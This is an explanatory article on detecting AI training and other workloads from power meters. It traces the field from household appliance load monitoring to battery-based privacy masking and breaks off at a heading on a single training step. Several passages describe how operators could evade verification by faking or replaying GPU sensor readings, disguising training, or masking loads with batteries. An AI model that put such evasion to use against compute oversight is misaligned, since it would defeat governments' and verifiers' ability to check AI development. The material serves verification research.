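# Identifying computing workloads from power traces and facility telemetry

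## What a power meter sees and what one can ask of it

Workload identification from power means working out what a computer is doing from a record of the electricity it draws. A workload is a kind of work, such as training an AI model (repeatedly updating its parameters), inference (running a finished model to produce outputs), cryptocurrency mining or scientific simulation. Each kind loads the processors, memory and network links differently, so the power trace, which is the series of readings over time, tends to have a recognisable shape. The method appeals mostly because it requires no access to the programs or data on the machine, but the observer has to infer the workload from a single fluctuating number.

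The most ordinary reason to connect workloads with power is to plan electricity supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, and explains why planners need more than this annual figure. Thousands of processors working in step can swing a site's load by megawatts. In Virginia in 2024, 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds of a line fault. Yet the large cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, and firms that lease out space often cannot tell how much power each rack is drawing.

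A planner mostly estimates the likely power draw of a known job, but a computing centre that forbids cryptocurrency mining has to work back from a load to the user who may be mining. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite Gangwal and colleagues (2019), who looked for covert mining in a processor's event counters rather than its power draw. Gangwal's group already predicted that miners might evade detection by mining less, at the expense of profit.

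Governments could face the same backward problem with much more at stake. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even rival states may want shared limits on AI, but that none will accept them if it cannot check the others. They propose six layers of checking, one of which includes power sensors outside the chips. A related domestic rule, in a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

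### From the utility meter to the chip

Electricity enters a data centre through transformers and backup supplies, then branches out to halls, racks, servers and individual chips. A meter can sit on any of these branches, and its position determines much of what it can show.

A facility meter measures the combined power use of a whole building, including the computers, the chillers, the pumps and the losses in between. By Vercellino and colleagues' figures, the computers can account for as much as 90% of the total. The meter can belong to the operator, who runs the machines, to the utility, or to a verifier, who reads the meter and checks what the operator has declared. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that meters a verifier could retrofit at the facility or rack input would take about ten readings a second. A billing meter may keep only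 one average for every 15 minutes.

Synchronised fluctuations stand out more than independent ones when a meter sums the power of thousands of machines. If N graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) fluctuate independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the combined fluctuation grows roughly as the square root of N. The combined swing grows as N when they rise and fall together, as in a large training run. With 10,000 GPUs, the synchronised swing is about 100 times larger, which is the main reason to hope that a distant meter can pick out training at all.

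A meter on one data hall leaves out the central cooling plant and the other halls, but still combines the AI servers' power with that of anything else in the room, such as racks of conventional processors. A meter on a rack covers some 8 to 12 server enclosures, along with power-conversion and sometimes cooling equipment. A meter on a single server covers only a handful of parts. The servers that Vercellino and colleagues used each had four NVIDIA H100 GPUs, two conventional processors, memory and storage. Their software took readings every tenth of a second from sensors built into the processors, not from a meter on the server's supply. Equipment at these levels ordinarily belongs to the operator, so a verifier would have to install or seal its own. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the distribution unit that feeds each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

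An observer can also clamp a probe around the cable that feeds a single GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this on an NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second. The auditor can own the probe, but needs physical access to the server and has to keep the probe secure. GPUs on plug-in cards draw most of their power through cables, but a cable probe misses the up to 75 watts they draw through the card slot. This type of probe also responds only to current that changes at 34 cycles a second or faster, so it does not register a steady draw. Slower changes show up indirectly, in the strength of the fast ripple, which Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calculates for every 2-millisecond frame of the recording.

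The last instrument on the path is the GPU's own power sensor, usually described as on-chip although it sits on the card's circuit board. Current flows through a small resistor, a monitoring circuit measures the voltage across it, and the driver software reports the result in watts. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested over 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a load that switched between high and low power. It found an error of ±5%, whereas NVIDIA's documentation claimed 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time, so changes in power during the other 75% did not affect the reading. The standard reading on recent cards was also an average over one second. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA added an instantaneous reading in 2023, but still lists slow sampling as a drawback of built-in sensors.

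For a verifier, the more serious problem is that software under the operator's control delivers these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator could invent them, or replay readings recorded during permitted work while running something else. But the sensor comes free with every card, and the same channel carries other telemetry (readings that equipment reports about itself) that an outside power probe doesn't provide, such as temperature, clock speed and memory use.

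Meters closer to the chip generally give more precise readings. A verifier with only a whole-site reading has to estimate the power drawn by everything other than the AI chips and subtract it, and each estimate adds error. But a few standard meters cover a site, whereas precise readings from each chip could require redesigning servers to fit thousands of small devices. A meter at any level measures only the power that passes through it, so Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

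### Sampling, averaging and spectral lines

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts on average, with swings of 15 megawatts above and below that once a second. Large training runs produce a similar pattern because their GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results. The rate at which this cycle repeats is called the iteration cadence.

If power draw rises and falls once a second, a meter that takes ten readings a second records ten points per cycle and shows the swing clearly. The sampling rate has to be more than twice the rate of the cycle. At exactly one reading a second, every reading falls on the same point of the cycle and the trace looks flat. If the cycle slows to 0.9 per second, each reading falls at a slightly different point, and the trace shows a false cycle lasting ten seconds, an effect called aliasing.

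Averaging is a separate matter from sampling. Many meters report the mean power over a window of time, and if the cycle has the shape of a sine wave with frequency *f*, a window of length *τ* multiplies the size of the swing by

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|,

the factor that Kimpson and colleagues use in their model of a facility meter. For a once-a-second cycle and a window of a tenth of a second, the factor is 0.98 and almost nothing is lost. At half a second it is 0.64. At one second it is zero, since each window takes in one complete cycle and the highs cancel the lows.

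A 15-minute window contains 900 complete cycles, so the swing again averages to zero. Even if the cadence is a little off and part of a cycle remains, the factor cannot be much above 1/(900π), about one part in 2,800. The 15-megawatt swing then shrinks to about 5 kilowatts in an average of 100 megawatts, and readings 15 minutes apart are too infrequent to identify a one-second cycle anyway. The readings still show the total energy and the broad shape of the day's load: when a load started, how long it stayed level and when it stopped.

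With fast enough readings, an analyst can compute a power spectrum, which sorts the variation in a trace by frequency. A steady cycle appears as a narrow peak, known as a spectral line, while irregular variation spreads across many frequencies. Longer recordings let the analyst distinguish closer frequencies. With five minutes of data, the analyst can tell apart cycles that differ by about 1/300 of a cycle per second.

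The spectral line matters more than the total amount of fluctuation. In the simulated traces of Kimpson and colleagues, inference varied more than training at around one cycle per second, but its spectrum had about a tenth of the contrast between peak and background. They built the inference half of the simulation themselves and had not checked it against measured traces, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The reason to expect a gap is better grounded. A service answering requests keeps changing which requests are in its batch, so its power draw is unlikely to follow a fixed rhythm.

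### Detection rates and false alarms

For a test that flags suspicious traces, the detection rate is the share of true cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right. Abstracts tend to quote accuracy, which is the easiest of the three to misread because it depends on the mix of true and innocent cases in the test set.

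Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2% accuracy, a 98.9% detection rate and a 3.1% false-alarm rate for a classifier of GPU sensor readings, tested on runs that nobody had disguised. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that really were training, was 97.4%. These figures imply that a little over half of the test cases were training. If a regulator applied the same test to 10,000 recordings, only 100 of which were training, it would flag about 99 of those and about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three quarters of the flags would be false. The test's accuracy would be about 97%, lower than the 99% that a test would achieve by never flagging anything.

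Whoever runs the test can trade false alarms against missed detections by moving the threshold for raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less, and a cloud provider to set the threshold higher to avoid accusing paying customers. The number of false alarms also depends on the length of a "case". A 1% false-alarm rate on five-minute stretches produces nearly three false alarms a day at a single meter, because a day has 288 such stretches. Kimpson also gives alarms per hour of monitoring, because that rate determines how often inspectors must investigate.

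### Honest and hiding operators

None of these rates means much without knowing what the operator was doing, if anything, to evade detection. An honest operator here is one that does not alter its work or its power supply to mislead a verifier, though it may still be breaking a rule. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish a compliant operator, which runs only what it declared, from a "benign" one, which trains without caring whether the meter readings reveal it. Both are honest in this sense. Their concealing operator trains and tries to hide it. It knows the detection method, the threshold and the meter's specification, and it controls the job schedule, any other loads on the supply, and any equipment between the computers and the meter, but it cannot tamper with the meter.

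Someone hiding a workload may also have much less control than that. Rahman and Tajdari separate the cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and controls only the programs that run on it, from the hardware operator, who controls all the software. A cloud provider watching a tenant can trust its own sensor readings, but a regulator watching a hardware operator can't trust the readings unless something in the hardware prevents tampering.

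Successfully classifying an honest operator's workloads shows how distinct they are, but very little about how hard they would be to disguise. Kimpson makes this point about the studies that recognise supercomputer jobs from their power signatures, all of which assume that nobody is hiding anything. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a determined state as the opponent and think that classifying chip activity from power is "likely difficult". They are more hopeful if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, because it could then collect correctly labelled examples of the workloads it has to recognise.

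### How much, what kind and what for

A reader of a power trace may want to know how much computation ran, what kind it was, or what it was for. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions is often of little use in answering another.

Take the amount first. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a machine as

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>,

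where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy that each one costs and *P*<sub>0</sub> the overhead for cooling, idling and the rest. The meter gives only *P*. If 400 watts remain after the overhead, the machine may be doing 400 trillion operations a second at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at two picojoules, and the trace is the same. The cost per operation varies widely with the number format, the values and where the data sit in memory, and the operator chooses all of these.

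The shape of a power trace is a better guide to the kind of work than its total. A spectral line near one cycle per second is a reason to suspect training, but it shows only that something on the site follows a regular schedule, and large batches of inference might do the same. Recognising training is also not enough to determine how large the run is.

Purpose is even harder to infer from power measurements. Kimpson recorded training runs that calculated every update to the model and then discarded it, so the GPU did the work of training without producing a trained model. His detector, which raises an alarm at any work unlike what the operator declared, flagged every window of these runs, just as it flagged training that kept its updates. To enforce a cap on the computation used in a training run, a verifier needs to know how much computation was done and what kind. A rule that developers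 must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it concerns the model itself, so Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier establish which models, data and code the operator used.

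## Recognising household appliances from one electricity meter

Engineers first took on this problem in houses. In the early 1980s, US electric utilities wanted to know how much electricity refrigerators, water heaters and other household appliances used. Laboratory tests couldn't show this because they didn't reproduce how families used the appliances, such as how often they opened the fridge door. The usual solution was to install a sensor on each appliance, but this was slow and expensive, and few householders would agree to it. George Hart, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to estimate the same figures from one meter outside the house. The technique is known as non-intrusive load monitoring. *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (Hart, 1992) brought together its theory, algorithms and field results.

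### Hart's method, step by step

The monitor measures voltage and current about once a second and uses them to calculate real power and reactive power. Real power, in watts, is the rate at which the house uses energy. Reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive (VAR), reflects energy that flows into the magnetic fields of motors and similar devices and back out during each cycle of the alternating current. A refrigerator's motor has a lot of reactive power, while a plain heater has almost none.

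Supply voltage drifts, and a heater draws more power when it rises. Hart, Kern and Schweppe, in their patent *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*, therefore convert every reading to what it would have been at 120 volts:

*P*<sub>120</sub> = *P* × (120/*V*)<sup>2</sup>.

In one example, the same appliances draw 840 watts at 110 volts and 1,000 watts at 120 volts. Adjusted to 120 volts, both readings are 1,000 watts, so the program doesn't mistake the change in voltage for an appliance switching on.

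The program then finds steps between steady power levels. It waits until the power has stayed within about 35 watts or VAR for two seconds, records the level, and subtracts the previous steady level. The wait excludes the brief surge when a motor starts. When the refrigerator in the patent's example turns on, the step is +200 watts and +100 VAR.

Next, the program plots the changes on a plane, with real power on one axis and reactive power on the other. An appliance causes roughly the same change each time it switches, so its changes form a cluster. The program pairs each "on" change with a later "off" change of about the same size, then multiplies the power by the time between the two changes to get the energy used.

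The last step is to name the appliance using a table of typical values. A US house has two 120-volt supply lines. A refrigerator normally adds 100 to 500 watts to one of them, while an electric water heater adds about 4,000 watts split equally between both. Timing can separate appliances of similar power. For example, a stove burner switches on and off every few seconds to hold its temperature, while an oven does so every few minutes.

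### Sums and combinations

The method depends on the fact that the power of separate appliances adds up. For *n* appliances that are either on or off, the total at time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = *s*<sub>1</sub>(*t*)*p*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)*p*<sub>n</sub> + *e*(*t*),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the power of appliance *i*, *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and *e* is measurement noise plus anything the list leaves out. Reactive power follows an equation of the same form.

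If each of *n* appliances can be on or off, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten appliances and over 33 million for 25. Many produce almost the same total power, so a single reading is rarely enough to tell which appliances are on. Hart's method avoids most of this search by comparing each step in the total with the *n* individual appliances, which works because two appliances seldom switch in the same second. However, if the program misses an "off" step, it keeps counting that appliance as on.

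Suppose a house has a 2,000-watt kettle, a 112-watt refrigerator with a reactive power of 80 VAR, and a set of filament lamps that draws 118 watts and no reactive power. The eight combinations are:

| Appliances on | Real power (W) | Reactive power (VAR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Refrigerator | 112 | 80 |
| Lamps | 118 | 0 |
| Refrigerator and lamps | 230 | 80 |
| Kettle | 2,000 | 0 |
| Kettle and refrigerator | 2,112 | 80 |
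| Kettle and lamps | 2,118 | 0 |
| All three | 2,230 | 80 |

Only the kettle can cause a 2,000-watt step. A step of about 115 watts could be the refrigerator or the lamps, since the 6-watt difference between them is well within the 35-watt tolerance. The program can tell them apart by their reactive power. If the second appliance were another motor of much the same design, reactive power would not help, and the program would have to rely on timing.

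### Field tests

*Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (Hart, 1989) reports that a prototype tested in three homes detected 75 to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. The output also showed that one resident regularly showered at noon. In another house, it showed when someone had made the bed, because the water bed's heater ran for shorter periods under the blankets. Hart doubted that US law gave householders much protection against this kind of monitoring, a question that courts later took up.

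A second test covered four houses in the north-eastern United States in 1987 and 1988. Norford and colleagues (1992), in *Non-Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring*, report that the monitor detected all 25 appliances that had their own meters for comparison. The analysts had to adjust a clustering setting before it detected two of the refrigerators. They also applied the naming rules by hand and inserted missing on and off events where the sequence made no sense. One water heater had only two anomalies in 117 events. The program detected stove burners poorly because it needed three seconds of steady power and they switched too quickly. The program also missed a clothes dryer switching off one day and switching on the next, so the dryer appeared to run from late in the evening until midday.

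In an online overview also titled *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, Hart divides appliances into simple on/off ones, multistate ones such as dishwashers, and continuously variable ones such as dimmed lights. He had extended the method to multistate appliances, but continuously variable ones remained difficult because they produce no steps in power.

Later researchers turned to hidden Markov models, which assign a probability to each move between an appliance's states and to the power readings each state produces. Software then finds the most probable sequence of states for the whole recording, so it can use later readings to correct earlier mistakes. Modelling every appliance at once brings back the 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so programs often approximate. Neural networks replaced the hand-written signatures with patterns learned from recordings of both the whole house and its individual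 appliances. These patterns can be long, such as a washing machine's full programme.

### Houses absent from the training data

A program trained on recordings from certain houses may work well only in those houses. Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, measured the difference in performance between training houses and unseen ones on REFIT, a public dataset of 20 British homes with about two years of readings at roughly eight-second intervals. Ombiro tried 270 combinations of model, input features and training method, each using real power and the time to detect whether one of five appliances was on.

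The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect program. The best combinations scored 0.548 when the training and test readings came from the same houses, and 0.447 when the test houses were new. A neural network scored 0.450 in the new houses, or 0.496 after calibration. In the same-house tests, the choice of appliance explained 38% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model explained 8%.

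Even the same-house score is modest. Refrigerators account for 79% of the "on" readings in that average, and they were on 31.5% of the time, so a program that always predicted "on" would score about 0.48 for them. The best model scored 0.556. Accuracy is again misleading, because two of the models were 99.6% accurate without ever detecting a microwave in use.

Ombiro's scores show how much testing a model in houses it has already seen can overstate its performance elsewhere. They aren't a fair test of Hart's method, since the models had no reactive power data and far less frequent readings. The scores are also based on individual readings, so they can't be compared with Hart's 75 to 90% of events.

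### Which film is on television

Recognising what a television is showing requires much finer detail than recognising that it is on. Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues tried to do this in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (2012), using a commercial smart meter that took a reading every two seconds in a private German home. The television's backlight dimmed in dark scenes, so the set used about 70 watts more when showing a white picture than a black one.

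The group calculated each film's expected power trace from the film itself, so they didn't need to record one in advance. They measured the brightness of every frame and assumed that power rises in proportion to brightness up to a threshold, then stays level. Averaging 50 frames at a time gave one predicted value for each meter reading. They slid five-minute pieces of the prediction (150 values) along the measured trace and looked for a high correlation. In a first test with no large appliances running, the openings of two films and a television episode gave correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

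Ordinary household activity can produce false matches. A dark scene followed by a bright one looks much like somebody switching on a lamp, so the group discarded pieces made up mostly of two flat levels. They then searched for 12 pieces that had passed this filter, using a correlation threshold of 0.85. The paper's text reports that they found 11, with one false match, but its results table lists 8 and no false matches for the same settings.

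On ordinary days in a household of four, a search for 653 films and programmes produced 35.5 false matches every 24 hours. Requiring two pieces of the same film to match eliminated them, though a library of every film ever made would presumably produce more chance matches. Results also depended on the hardware. Of five other televisions, one gave no correlation above 0.85 for any of three films and a television show, and another exceeded 0.85 for only one film.

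Live television is easier to identify, because there are only a few dozen channels and the broadcast schedule fixes the timing. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) reports 93.6% accuracy among 20 channels. The test used household noise recorded in real homes, but assumed that at most one television was on and that its picture had no delay.

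### Which web page a computer is loading

Clark, Mustafa and colleagues (2013), in *Current Events*, took measurements at a single wall socket instead of for a whole house. They put a small resistor inside the socket and recorded the current 250,000 times a second while a computer loaded the front pages of 51 websites. Hart and colleagues had seen no advantage in taking more than about ten readings a second, but they were looking for appliances switching on and off.

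The web pages were hard to tell apart in the raw trace. Clark and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the variation fell into each of 500 frequency bands and trained one classifier per page on those 500 numbers. They loaded each page about 90 times on each of two similar MacBooks, trained on half of the recordings and tested on the rest. Average precision and detection rate were both 99%. Encrypting the connection made no difference for the three pages they tried, since the computer still did the same work to display the page. Cutting the sampling rate to about 7,800 readings a second lowered the scores by only 9%.

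The group tested the classifiers on 441 pages outside the set and found a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. The description suggests that this is the rate per comparison. If so, there would have been about 360 false matches, an average of about 0.8 per page, because each page went through 51 classifiers.

The classifiers also transferred badly between computers. When the group trained them on a MacBook and tested them on a Lenovo laptop running Windows, or the reverse, precision and detection rate never exceeded 10%. Training on recordings from both machines raised them to about 98% for the five pages tested. Changes in timing also reduced accuracy. When the computer loaded Google through Tor, an anonymity network that slows the connection by relaying traffic through several other machines, the classifier recognised 2 of 91 loads. An observer who had included Tor recordings in the training set might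 have done better.

### From houses to data centres

The film experiment is the nearest household equivalent to checking a declared AI workload. Greveler and colleagues knew what power trace to expect from each film before anyone played it, and a verifier with access to the declared code could know the same for a workload. But the poor transfer between houses, televisions and laptops suggests the verifier would need recordings from the same type of hardware, and probably from the same site.

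Hart's step-matching is much harder to apply to data centres. A house contains a few dozen appliances that mostly differ from one another, while a data centre may contain thousands of identical GPUs. If *n* identical machines are each either on or off, the total power has only *n* + 1 possible values, so at best a meter can count the machines that are on. But a GPU's power also varies with its work, so different numbers of GPUs can produce the same total. For example, 1,000 GPUs drawing 350 watts each and 500 drawing 700 watts each both total 350 kilowatts.

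Reactive power is also less useful. Norford and colleagues had found that manufacturers could modify computers' power supplies so that, once running steadily, the computers were indistinguishable from plain heaters in the monitor's readings. They proposed using the start-up surge to tell such equipment apart, but a server that runs for months rarely produces one. *Determination of Load Composition Using Spectral Envelope Estimates* adds that very large facilities typically have too many loads and switching events for step detection to work reliably, and proposes estimating the mix of loads instead. Large training runs could be identified another way, because their GPUs' power draw rises and falls together, whereas Hart's method relied on appliances switching independently.

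Clark and colleagues tested encryption and Tor as possible countermeasures, but nobody in the other experiments tried to hide their activity. Hart expected that to change. He wrote that a householder could make the monitor almost useless by charging and discharging a battery at random, although the masking itself would be visible.

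## Hiding household activity with batteries and water heaters

Hart's idea of masking a house with a battery gained importance when utilities began installing smart meters, which report a home's load every few minutes or more often, instead of once a month. The battery sits between the meter and the house's wiring. If the appliances draw *d*(*t*) watts at time *t* and the battery charges at *b*(*t*) watts, the meter shows

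*u*(*t*) = *d*(*t*) + *b*(*t*),

where *b* is negative when the battery is discharging. Suppose a house draws a steady 500 watts and the battery charges at 100 watts, so the meter reads 600. Somebody then boils a 2,000-watt kettle for three minutes. If the battery switches at once to supplying 1,900 watts, the meter stays at 600. The battery then needs 57 minutes of charging at 100 watts to recover the energy it gave up.

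### Constant, stepped and random loads

The simplest approach is to keep the metered load constant. *Privacy for Smart Meters* (Kalogridis, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2010) proposed a rule now known as "best effort", which holds the load at its most recent value whenever the battery can. *Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring* (McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello, 2011) introduced non-intrusive load leveling (NILL), which aims for a target load and has rules for when the battery cannot maintain it. If the charge falls below 20%, the controller raises the metered load to recharge the battery quickly. If the battery fills up, the controller lowers the metered load to just below what the house is using, so that the battery slowly drains. After either response, it adjusts the target towards the home's recent average demand.

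Both schemes can expose real demand when the battery is nearly empty or full. In *Minimizing private data disclosures in the smart grid*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2012) instead used the battery to round the metered load to fixed steps. With 500-watt steps, the meter of a house drawing 1,230 watts could read 1,000 watts while the battery supplies the other 230, or 1,500 watts while the battery absorbs 270. The controller can therefore choose the level that keeps the battery away from its limits. Rounding also destroys information, since a demand of 1,240 watts could produce the same reading. In a summary of the work for a Purdue University seminar, Yang reported that four stepping algorithms revealed less than best effort or NILL did.

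A third approach is to randomise the load. *Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging* (Backes and Meiser, 2012) uses the battery to add random amounts to the load or subtract them. This noise provably guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the hidden data can alter the probability of any given output.

McLaughlin and colleagues simulated NILL using 29 to 61 days of second-by-second readings from each of four homes in the north-eastern United States. The simulated battery stored 6 kilowatt-hours and could deliver up to 7.2 kilowatts (60 amps at 120 volts). The researchers estimated how much an appliance-recognition program could learn by counting pairs of upward and downward steps in power of about the same size, much as Hart's method does. NILL reduced the number of pairs by 95 to 97%.

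Many of the remaining pairs came from the battery's own behaviour. McLaughlin and colleagues report that only 1.1 to 5.9 pairs a day matched real changes in demand, but they left out steps smaller than about 60 watts, roughly the draw of one light bulb, because they thought a controller could easily imitate them. These small steps made up at least 93% of the real pairs that survived. If they are included, the homes still exposed about 90 to 260 pairs a day, compared with 3,700 to 5,900 before masking. The test only counted steps, so it doesn't show how many appliances a recognition program could have identified.

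### Measuring the leak

Counting steps assumes that the observer looks for steps. Varodayan and Khisti, in *Smart Meter Privacy Using a Rechargeable Battery* (2011), wanted a measure that made no assumption about the observer's method, so they used mutual information. Let *X* be the true load and *Y* the metered load. The entropy *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information

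*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces that uncertainty. For a long series of readings, the information leakage rate is the mutual information between the whole true series and the whole metered series, divided by the number of readings. A rate of zero means that the meter reveals nothing about the true load, while a rate equal to the entropy of *X* per reading means that it reveals everything.

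One calculation of the leakage rate uses a very small model. At each time step the appliances use either 0 or 1 unit of energy, with equal probability, and the meter also records 0 or 1. The battery holds one unit, so it is either empty or full. When the battery is empty, the house must buy a unit if the appliances are on; if they are off, it can buy a unit to charge the battery or buy nothing. When the battery is full, the house must buy nothing if the appliances are off; if they are on, it can buy a unit or use the stored one.

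A battery that never charges leaks the full 1 bit per step, because the meter shows the true load. A battery that charges or discharges at every opportunity also leaks 1 bit per step, because the meter shows the true load one step late.

The best-effort rule leaks 0.68 bits because the meter reading changes only when the battery can no longer hold it steady. When the reading drops from 1 to 0, an observer knows that the appliances are off and the battery is full. The battery can then cover one step of demand before the meter has to return to 1. So if the meter shows 0 for five steps and then 1, the appliances were off in the first step and on in exactly one of the next four. The observer is uncertain only about which of those four steps it was.

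The best policy Varodayan and Khisti found was to toss a fair coin whenever the battery had a choice. This leaks 0.50 bits per step, 26% less than best effort. If an observer starts out not knowing whether the battery is full or empty, the two states remain equally likely after every reading. A reading of 0 leaves a one-in-four chance that the appliances were on, though later readings reduce this uncertainty. When the appliances were on 89% of the time, the true load had an entropy of 0.50 bits per step. Best effort leaked 0.31 of those bits and the best random policy leaked 0.23, again 26% less.

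Real household demand has many levels and depends on earlier demand. *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery* (2015) showed how to calculate the best policy when each step's demand depends on the previous step's. *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel* (2017) proposed a charging policy that keeps the leakage rate below a fixed limit for any random pattern of demand.

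A low average leakage rate can hide a serious leak. For example, a kettle that runs for three minutes can show up clearly on the meter but barely change the average for the day. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) tested 25 proposed privacy measures and found 20 of them ineffective. A variant of mutual information worked best for judging how well a scheme hid appliance use.

### Battery size, cost and the long-run total

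A battery can change when a house takes energy from the grid, but it cannot make the house's energy use disappear. Over any period,

metered energy = energy used + change in stored energy + losses.

The stored energy cannot change by more than the battery's capacity *C*. Ignoring losses, the average metered power over a period *T* can therefore differ from the true average by at most *C*/*T*. An average US home uses about 24 kilowatt-hours a day, so a 6-kilowatt-hour battery could change one day's metered total by at most 25%. Over 30 days the limit is 0.8%. Losses only add to the metered total. The same limit applies to any energy store behind a meter, including one at a data centre.

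In the NILL simulations, the metered load over days and weeks looked much like the original. One family had gone away for a week in spring, and an absence like that would still be visible.

A local generator is an exception to the rule because its energy never passes through the meter. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2017) found that leakage fell as more renewable energy became available, though taking full advantage of that energy required a larger battery. *Increasing Smart Meter Privacy Through Energy Harvesting and Storage Devices* (2013) found that a larger battery greatly reduced leakage, and calculated how much further a household with its own energy source could reduce it by wasting some energy.

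Larger batteries cost more, and frequent use wears batteries out. If a home draws 3 kilowatts above its target, a full 6-kilowatt-hour battery can supply the excess for at most two hours. McLaughlin and colleagues estimated that a lead-acid battery of this size would cost about $1,000 and last one or two years. Under tariffs that charge more at peak times, the battery saved their simulated homes about $2.50 to $19 a month by moving some consumption to cheaper hours. These savings would cover only part of the cost of replacing the battery.

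Chen, Irwin and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Combined Heat and Privacy* that 6 kilowatt-hours of usable storage costs $708 a year, about half of an average US electricity bill. The battery and its electronics also lose at least 20% of the energy they store. Chen and colleagues calculated that a dummy load, which would waste electricity to keep the meter reading near the home's peak demand, could compete with a battery on cost.

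### Telling whether anyone is home

Slow changes in load can show whether anyone is home, even when the battery hides individual appliances. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simple attack on minute-by-minute readings. The attack flagged the home as occupied when the average power, its variance or its range rose above the night-time level, and merged flagged periods less than an hour apart. They ran it on one day's readings from one home in three forms: unmasked, masked by NILL, and masked by LS2, the best version of one of Yang's stepping algorithms.

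In the results below, the detection rate is the share of occupied time identified as occupied, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty time misidentified as occupied. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds of error into a score that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

| Metered load | Battery (kWh) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
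| Unmasked | None | 80% | 3% | 0.78 |
| NILL | 6 | 71% | 0% | 0.74 |
| LS2 | 0.5 | 45% | 8% | 0.42 |

NILL made little difference because the battery tended to run out during busy periods, when people were home. Chen and colleagues describe both masked scores as close to the original, but this is hard to accept for LS2, which cut the detection rate almost in half with a twelfth of the storage. Even so, the attack still did far better than guessing. One day in one home is too little evidence to rank the two schemes.

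Chen and colleagues stored heat instead of electricity. A typical 50-gallon electric water heater uses about 13.5 kilowatt-hours a day and can do much of its heating at any time before someone needs the water. The heater can't return electricity to the house, so it can only raise the metered load. Their controller used the heater to fill in some of the periods of low load. When the residents were out, it also varied the heater's power to imitate appliances, using patterns recorded in the same home. It used the residents' phones to detect when the house was empty.

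In a simulation using a summer week of real data from one home, the controller reduced the attack's MCC from 0.44 to 0.045, close to random guessing. The home never ran out of hot water. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the attack was already much less successful on that week's unmasked data.

The group also built a prototype, using 18 dimmable lamps in place of a water heater. It showed that a computer could shape a home's load in real time, but did not test whether a real tank could store enough heat. Even in the simulation, the tank sometimes reached full temperature and could absorb no more energy, which again exposed low demand while the home was empty. Chen and colleagues argue that the method adds nothing to the electricity bill, since the heater would have used the energy anyway. But the method requires an electric water heater, which only about 38%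 of US homes had at the time.

Koo, Lin and Bagchi (2017) argued in *RL-BLH* that most existing battery schemes hid only fast variation, while others needed a statistical model of the household's habits in advance. Their controller instead learns how to use the battery to hide slower patterns and lower the bill.

An observer who knows how the masking works may do better than these attacks. McLaughlin and colleagues expected this of NILL but did not test it. A sudden burst of visible steps suggests that the battery is recharging after running low, so the observer can infer its state at that moment. An observer could also compare readings from before and after the household installed the battery to learn which masked patterns correspond to which appliances. The household could add false steps to mislead anyone making this comparison. Varodayan and Khisti's leakage rates account for an observer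 who knows the battery's policy, but only in a house with two levels of demand and a battery that holds one unit.

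## Measured power profiles of AI training and inference

A GPU in a data centre can stay on for months, and its power changes because its work changes, whereas a household's load changes mostly when somebody switches an appliance on or off. The GPU draws the most power when its arithmetic units are multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), less when they are waiting for data from the card's memory, and least when the whole chip is waiting for other machines. Training and inference both go through these states, but in different proportions and with different timing.

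### One training step

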